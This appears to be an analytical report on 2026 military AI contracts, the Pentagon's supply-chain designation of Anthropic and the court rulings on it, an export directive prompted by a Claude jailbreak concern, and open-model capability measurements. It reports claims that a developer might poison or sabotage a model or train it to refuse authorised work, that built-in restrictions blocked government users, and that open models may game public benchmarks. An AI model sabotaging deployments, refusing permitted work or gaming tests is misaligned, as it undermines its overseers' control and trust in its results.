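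The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that no law forbids the military to use lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). The main restraint is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the government to the policies in force when it signed. The published text gives a date for the directive where it deals with testing, but no date where it deals with human control.

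OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The military can use it only through the cloud, and the company filters what passes through. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when it loses its radio link, but less so for software that picks targets at a headquarters and sends them to a weapon. In that case, the company's filters and security-cleared staff would have to detect what was happening.

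OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on surveillance on 2 March, after the original announcement. Under the clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban also covers deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because an agency that monitors foreigners often picks up Americans' messages too. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

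Google followed at the end of April. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), but Google didn't publish the terms. Public knowledge of them comes from a report in The Information, which eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) summarises. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

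If that report is accurate, Google conceded more than OpenAI did, because Google has to help change its filters while OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own. "Should not" is also weaker than "shall not". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports critics' argument that the companies' commitments rest on contract language that isn't legally binding. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal, fearing that the company would be unable to see how the military used its AI on a classified network.

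On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's cloud division, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and a start-up called Reflection. Two months later Warren wrote that Congress still had no meaningful details of the terms, and asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

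Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. A law binds everyone, and courts can enforce it. If the Pentagon breaks its agreement with OpenAI, the remedy the company mentions is terminating the contract, and OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach.

### How much the money matters to the companies

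Biddle reports that OpenAI's $200 million contract lasts two years, so OpenAI could receive at most $100 million a year on average. The table compares that amount with the total revenue of three of the four companies, assuming each company's contract also lasts two years.

| Company | Total revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion a year (rate at end of October 2026) | 0.1 ÷ 81 = 0.12% |
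| OpenAI | $13.07 billion (2025) | 0.1 ÷ 13.07 = 0.77% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | about $350 billion (2024) | 0.1 ÷ 350 = 0.03% |

Anthropic's figure is a run rate, which scales up a recent short period to a full year. It comes from a filing with the US financial regulator, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its actual revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. OpenAI's figure comes from a leaked financial statement, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) treats as reported rather than filed. OpenAI's operating loss in the same year was $20.92 billion, so $100 million would have covered less than 0.5% of it.

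These shares leave out some military income. The classified agreements have no published price, and the companies also sell to the Pentagon through contractors such as Palantir. Separate deals are missing too, such as the $48 million cloud contract between Google and the Defense Logistics Agency that The American Conservative mentions. Even so, the military would have to spend $8.1 billion a year, 81 times the annual average under the 2025 ceiling, to supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate. Sacra, a market research firm, reports that no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

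xAI is harder to judge. Its parent, SpaceX, launches satellites for the American military and intelligence agencies, so the government matters to it far more than an AI contract would suggest.

The other three companies could each lose the contract with little effect on their finances, so money is a poor explanation of why they would obey the Pentagon. That counts against one part of Goertzel's mechanism. The companies still aren't independent, because a government can do much more to a supplier than stop paying it. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and has to pay for them mostly with revenue from commercial customers. If a government action frightened those customers away, Anthropic would lose far more than any military contract is worth.

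### Does the military depend on its suppliers?

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the Pentagon depends on technology companies more than they depend on it. During the Second World War, government planners told industry what to make and set prices and wages. From the late 1970s, the Pentagon increasingly left private companies to develop technology, hoping that competition would make innovation faster and cheaper, and it lost much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. But when budgets fell after the Cold War, defence companies merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

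Their main AI example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find targets and other intelligence in battlefield data. Google withdrew the following year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and uses AI tools to turn it into targeting recommendations. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The language models inside it come from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Toh and Mullins argue that because the military mostly rents these systems, it has little ability to inspect or control the models and data behind its decisions.

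The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, accidentally tested this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. That is fast for a military bureaucracy and suggests that one laboratory's model can often replace another's. But the Pentagon had an obvious reason to make the change look easy, and a count of workflows treats a minor office task the same as a targeting system. In October, Toh and Mullins still considered it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that it was struggling to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from critical systems.

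The Pentagon seems able to replace any one AI laboratory, given time, but it still needs some of them. A platform that holds years of military data is harder to replace than a model, so Toh and Mullins want the government to start by rebuilding its own control of data. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first, and they don't want the military to stop buying commercial technology.

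If the American military can't build, inspect or readily replace the AI systems it uses, a few companies might hold much of the power in a state-aligned future, even with a president nominally in charge.

### China and Europe

China has tried to join its civilian and military industries through a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in the 2010s. Under this policy, the People's Liberation Army is supposed to draw on private companies and universities as well as the state-owned arms groups. The army publishes many of its tenders and awards, although not the most secret ones. It still buys AI from the state-owned groups, but also from private firms outside the traditional defence industry.

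This fits Goertzel's picture of the Chinese state and industry as a single contender, but it is weak evidence about the country's leading AI developers. A developer that publishes its models' weights can be useful to the army without winning a contract, and even American companies can be unwilling suppliers. In July 2026 the defence news site that carried Albon's report wrote that Chinese military researchers had reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, though no procurement record would list either company as a seller.

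The clearest European case involving a developer of large models is France's framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement, which the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in January 2026, lets all the French armed services use Mistral's models and software on French infrastructure. France wanted a supplier that no foreign government could cut off. Mistral therefore combines open weights with close ties to a state.

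Some European militaries rely on an American supplier. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025, and several European armies now share it as a command platform. A government that buys this way is aligned with a company over which it has little legal power.

### Beyond the written terms

A contract is good evidence of what a military bought, when, and on what conditions, but much worse evidence of how soldiers then use the product. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after the defence secretary had banned them. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

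Oversight terms are equally hard to judge from the released documents. OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of its text. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for their classified-network agreements, where one would be most likely to appear.

AI companies and the Pentagon also influence each other in ways that contracts don't record. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon planned a working group in which leaders of the AI laboratories and cloud companies would meet its policy and operations staff. Warren cites a press report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic, which had signed none of them, to accept the "any lawful use" standard.

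## Case reports: what happened when the US government and an AI company disagreed

Disputes are a better test than contracts of Goertzel's claim that states will absorb the frontier companies, because they show what a government can make a company do against its will. In the first half of 2026 the US government had two public disputes with Anthropic, one over what the military could do with the company's models and the other over who could use them.

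### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and before March 2026 it had recorded no concern about the company as a supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this largely undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

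The government version, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the commercial one. They allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits.

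Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job and a mistake could kill people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

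The Pentagon's case was about who decides military policy. Michael has argued, in a remark that Toh and Mullins quote, that one private company can't hold the rules and policies of the American military. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. It explains why the Pentagon might refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but not why it needed to do more than buy from another company.

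Hegseth threatened to do much more at a meeting on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

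In the end Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, the law that might let Washington direct the whole frontier industry.

### The designation

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its invoices. Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days, some within hours.

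Michael finished a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations, questioned the use of Claude in one, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

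Anthropic disputed the technical claims. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and the company can't access military systems to alter it or switch it off. The "approval role" referred to a December meeting. By Michael's account, Anthropic said there that the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic apparently meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as a veto.

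On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts, opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenge to each designation went to a different court. Section 3252 of the military code is the narrower law and covers the Pentagon's own supply chain, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged that designation before Lin in San Francisco, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers purchasing across the federal government. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

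Lin provisionally blocked the measures before her in late March and struck them down on 27 August. Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, and the Pentagon's own instructions had described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The law also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any. It does not let him forbid contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work.

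Lin also found that the stated reasons were a pretext. By then the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

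The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

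Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two of the facts behind that conclusion. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a current overseas operation. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

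The two rulings concern different statutes, so they don't formally contradict each other, but the judges disagreed about how much the Pentagon had to show. Everyone accepts that Anthropic trains Claude and could train a future version to refuse more. Lin wanted evidence that the company would do this maliciously, and she noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The appeals court's majority considered a reasonable fear enough and left it to the president and the secretary to judge the risk.

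Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November.

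For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. It can't stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else, and the agencies covered by Lin's ruling can't enforce Trump's ban.

### Why Claude was hard to remove

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, from early March to the start of September, to remove Claude. Well after that deadline, Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the military had adequately replaced it.

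Part of the explanation is that Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks, and that much of the military's access to it came through other companies' products. A contractor that switches the model in a planning tool has to test the tool again, and the new model needs its own security checks and evaluations before anyone can use it for operations. Anthropic's own clearance took a year and a half. Claude could still be replaced, but these delays gave the Pentagon a reason to want the company's cooperation for months after declaring it a threat. Trump's order reflected this by telling Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out and threatening civil and criminal consequences if it wasn't.

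Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking more of the company's technology. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing senior officials on it. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model. Lin's injunction was in force, so agencies were free to deal with the company. She still asked why the government would seek help with sensitive work from a firm it believed might sabotage its systems, and the government offered no evidence to explain this.

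### The directive of 12 June

In the second dispute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

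Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had safeguards against dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 went to a more limited group with some of those safeguards removed. According to Anthropic, the government was worried that a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, might let people use Fable 5 for restricted cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

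That complaint resembles the one about Michael's memorandum, but the government had a better excuse this time. Attackers can exploit a working jailbreak as soon as they learn of it, so waiting for a full written case gives them more time to do so. A detailed description of the method would also be dangerous if attackers obtained it.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but it led to a shutdown for everyone because of how export law treats people and how companies use AI. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The directive therefore covered foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every person whose request reached the models.

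Anthropic had no easy way to find out users' nationalities. Many requests come from other companies' software, which sends text to the model automatically and passes the answer on. If an American bank has built Fable 5 into a tool for checking code, Anthropic can see that requests come from the bank, but not whether the engineer behind a given request is American or Canadian. An automated overnight job may have no engineer behind it at all. The bank and every other customer would have to check their staff and contractors and block some of them. Anthropic instead switched off both models for all customers and left older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

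The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after 18 days and talks with the company. Both sides had reasons to settle. Developers can often block a particular jailbreak without withdrawing the model, so Anthropic may have been able to offer a fix. The government's directive was aimed at foreigners but had also cut Americans off from the models. The dates alone don't show who gave way. The government may have got the fix it wanted, or it may have decided that the shutdown was doing more harm than the flaw.

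The administration had rejected compulsory licensing of new models, but this directive had much the same effect as withdrawing a licence. It worked because Anthropic had not published the weights. The directive is good evidence that the US government can control access to a closed American model at very short notice.

### From orders to promises

The government's arrangements with the wider industry have been much softer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and the companies were proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Because the measures are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have accepted obligations or merely discussed them, and cannot check whether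 they comply. Secrecy may still be sensible for the details of a security flaw.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public but voluntary. Six companies signed it alongside the president on 29 September. Anthropic was one of them, although it had lost in the D.C. Circuit four days earlier and the president had called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" in February.

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter, which fits Goertzel's account of how states draw companies in. But a task force has no power of its own over a private company, so it has to rely on powers Congress has given to particular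 agencies, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The deadlines implement the accord and are also voluntary, so a company that missed one would be embarrassed but would not have broken a law.

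The measures that covered the leading companies together were voluntary promises, while the designation and the export directive were binding and applied to only one company. The promises may still be hard to refuse, because all six companies had watched the government try to cut one of them off from every military contractor in the country.

### Alliance, coercion or bargaining

One reading of these events is that the state and the frontier companies are close allies who had a disagreement. Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies for years and accepted nearly every military use, with its two limits as the exceptions. It briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and spent its own money helping to secure critical software.

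But allies don't usually try to ruin each other. Anthropic told Lin's court that reinstating the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, and the government did not rebut the figure. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most its Pentagon contract could pay in an average year. The rest of the industry seems to have been alarmed too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. It lists one brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

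Coercion describes the government's methods better. It made threats, set a deadline and then punished Anthropic for refusing. But if the government wanted Claude without the two limits, coercion hadn't worked by November. Anthropic was still in court, and the Pentagon was still replacing the company's models. The threats may have had more effect on other companies, several of which accepted "any lawful use" terms for classified work. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so some of them might have signed anyway.

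The coercion reading fits the June directive much better, since Anthropic obeyed it at once. The difference seems to lie in what the government wanted. It can order a company to stop doing something, and a closed model makes the order easy to carry out. It is harder to make a company build or supply something it objects to, because the government must either get the company's engineers to cooperate or use a power like the Defense Production Act and defend that in court. Goertzel's state-aligned future requires the state to direct what companies build, but in these two cases the government only managed to exclude and suspend.

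By expelling Anthropic from its supply chain, the Pentagon pushed a leading developer of closed models further from the military. If the exclusion stands and Anthropic keeps growing on commercial revenue, it will be a fairly clear example of a closed but independent developer, which the two-futures view does not account for.

A third possibility is that these were negotiations between parties that need each other. This explains the oddest facts better than the other readings do. Michael was still exchanging drafts with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat, the government sought access to Mythos while defending its ban in court, and both sides signed the accord. A threat to label a supplier dangerous makes more sense as a bargaining move than as a security finding, which is roughly what Lin concluded.

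Bargaining is also the hardest reading for events to refute, since almost any outcome short of surrender looks like a negotiation. It is therefore informative only with an account of what each side needed. The government wanted the most capable models, and time to replace the ones it had. Anthropic hardly needed the military's money, but it did need the government not to frighten its other customers or switch off its products. That is a weaker position than the phrase "need each other" implies. Lin's injunction probably made a large difference, because without it Anthropic would have spent the spring negotiating while every military contractor was under orders to drop it. A company in a country without independent courts would have had little to bargain with.

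Bargaining on unequal terms fits the whole sequence best, but two disputes are a small sample, and both involved the same company and the same administration. Anthropic was also an unusual opponent because its leaders regarded the limits as part of the reason the company exists, and its commercial revenue could pay for a long fight. A smaller firm, or one whose parent launches military satellites, might have conceded within the three days Hegseth allowed. If it had done so privately, there would have been no lawsuit and no public record, so the disputes outsiders can study probably overstate how often companies resist. A refusal by OpenAI or Google would be more informative than a third dispute with Anthropic.

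## Measurements: how good open models are, who makes them and who uses them

The June directive against Claude Fable 5 worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private, so state control of AI depends partly on how good the downloadable models are. At the end of 2026, the best of them trail the best closed models by roughly four to eight months in general ability. Most come from China, and a handful of companies decide whether to release more.

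### How far open models trail

As yaroslavvb explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, also in June, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 80. A lag in months can therefore stay small while the gap in scores grows.

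Estimates of how good open models are vary with the tests used. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own combined score, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the result for one leading Chinese model. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine benchmarks with public questions to eight with private questions. The UK's AI Security Institute looked at hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives Progress Index figures for two of the newest models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched the index in October.

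| Source | What the testers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
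| Progress Index, December 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The general lag has grown a little from the three months Epoch AI estimated in October 2025. The lag in hacking has shrunk from the six to ten months that the British institute estimated for early 2025, according to The Decoder.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, changed opinion more than any other model. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded to the launch with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap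 with U.S*. That was true of some skills, such as front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), where Kimi K3 ranked above every other model. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics on which some closed models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder.

Government testers found a similar weakness in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps needed to attack a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When it tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in about 20 cases. But the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, which members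 of the public can't do, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For most people, the practical difference was therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

### Why benchmarks can hide part of the lag

Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can train the model on similar ones. The model then does better on the benchmark than on new work. This could happen with any model, but the gap between results on public and private benchmarks suggests open models benefit more.

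The gap between a model and the leader can depend heavily on the choice of tests. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in its Intelligence Index to prevent gaming, and in October it went further, so that 60% of the index now rests on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, trailed the leading model by 3 points on the version before the October change and by 12 points on the new one. Private questions can't explain the whole increase, because Artificial Analysis also added a test of scientific research, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

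The coding results are just as uneven. K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that measures whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the model's changes, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

Two other things make open models look better than they are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that Moonshot's model got its scores at maximum effort, typically using far more text to reason than its American rivals. He guessed that it was about six months behind overall. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't compare open models with them. Epoch's four-month estimate is therefore probably too low for difficult, unfamiliar work, although it may be about right for everyday programming.

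### Who makes the leading open models

The table lists the main developers of open-weight models. Start-ups gain new shareholders with every funding round, so it gives only their best-known backers.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight model | Owner and source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Private; venture capital, and Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng; at first, profits from his hedge fund |
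| Z.AI | China | GLM-5.3 | Listed in Hong Kong; earlier investors include city government funds |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen series | Listed; online shopping and cloud computing |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo V2.5 Pro | Listed; phones, appliances and cars |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Listed; online shopping and cloud computing |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 | Listed; advertising and cloud computing |
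| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | Investors, and sales of closed models |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | Private; venture capital, the chip-equipment maker ASML and a French state bank |
| Allen Institute for AI | United States | Olmo series | Nonprofit; the late Paul Allen's fortune, and grants |

Very few of these developers are independent of both large companies and states. Alibaba, Xiaomi, Amazon, Google and OpenAI are large companies, and Alibaba has a stake in Moonshot. Z.AI has received money from Chinese cities, and Mistral has a state investor and an agreement with the French armed forces. That leaves DeepSeek and the Allen Institute. DeepSeek's founder controls it, but the Chinese government can compel its cooperation. The Allen Institute has the strongest claim to independence, although it too has accepted support from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. It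 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, but its models are well behind the frontier. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) observes that projects like this usually get less attention and use than large companies' models.

A grant or a minority shareholding doesn't give the funder control, so it would be unfair to say that states or conglomerates control all ten developers. But none of the ten resembles the network of many equal participants that Goertzel wants.

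The big American companies also tend to publish models weaker than the ones they sell. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before its closed flagship, GPT-5. Epoch AI scores the open model at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150, a wider gap than the 8-point average between open and closed models.

Chinese developers have come closer to the frontier with far less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. GPT-5 scored less than 2 points higher but took about eleven times as many operations, according to an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. This could mean that small groups will soon be able to train strong models too, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the frontier first with so little computing power. Methods had improved in the months between the two releases, and Chinese developers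 may have learned from American models' answers.

### Who uses them

Open models have become much more useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

Open models' share of AI use is harder to establish. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American developers accounted for slightly less. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, reported that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025.

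Neither figure measures market share. Automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, while a hospital can download a model once and use it for years. Closed models have no downloads, so Hugging Face's counts can't show how open models compare with them. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or runs an open model on their own machines. Both figures also predate Kimi K3. They are decent evidence that Chinese models lead among open ones, but not a reliable measure of how much of the world's AI use is open.

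### Military use without a contract

In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to take back the weights the researchers had. Meta then changed its policy to allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI produced Defense Llama, a version for military planning. In 2025 Reuters found Chinese army tenders that referred to DeepSeek's models. Wired reported the same year that EdgeRunner, an American company whose software runs on soldiers' own devices, had adapted OpenAI's gpt-oss for military work.

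These cases show interest and some development, but not how much either army relies on open models in operations. A tender records only what a unit asked for, and ChatBIT was a research project based on an old model.

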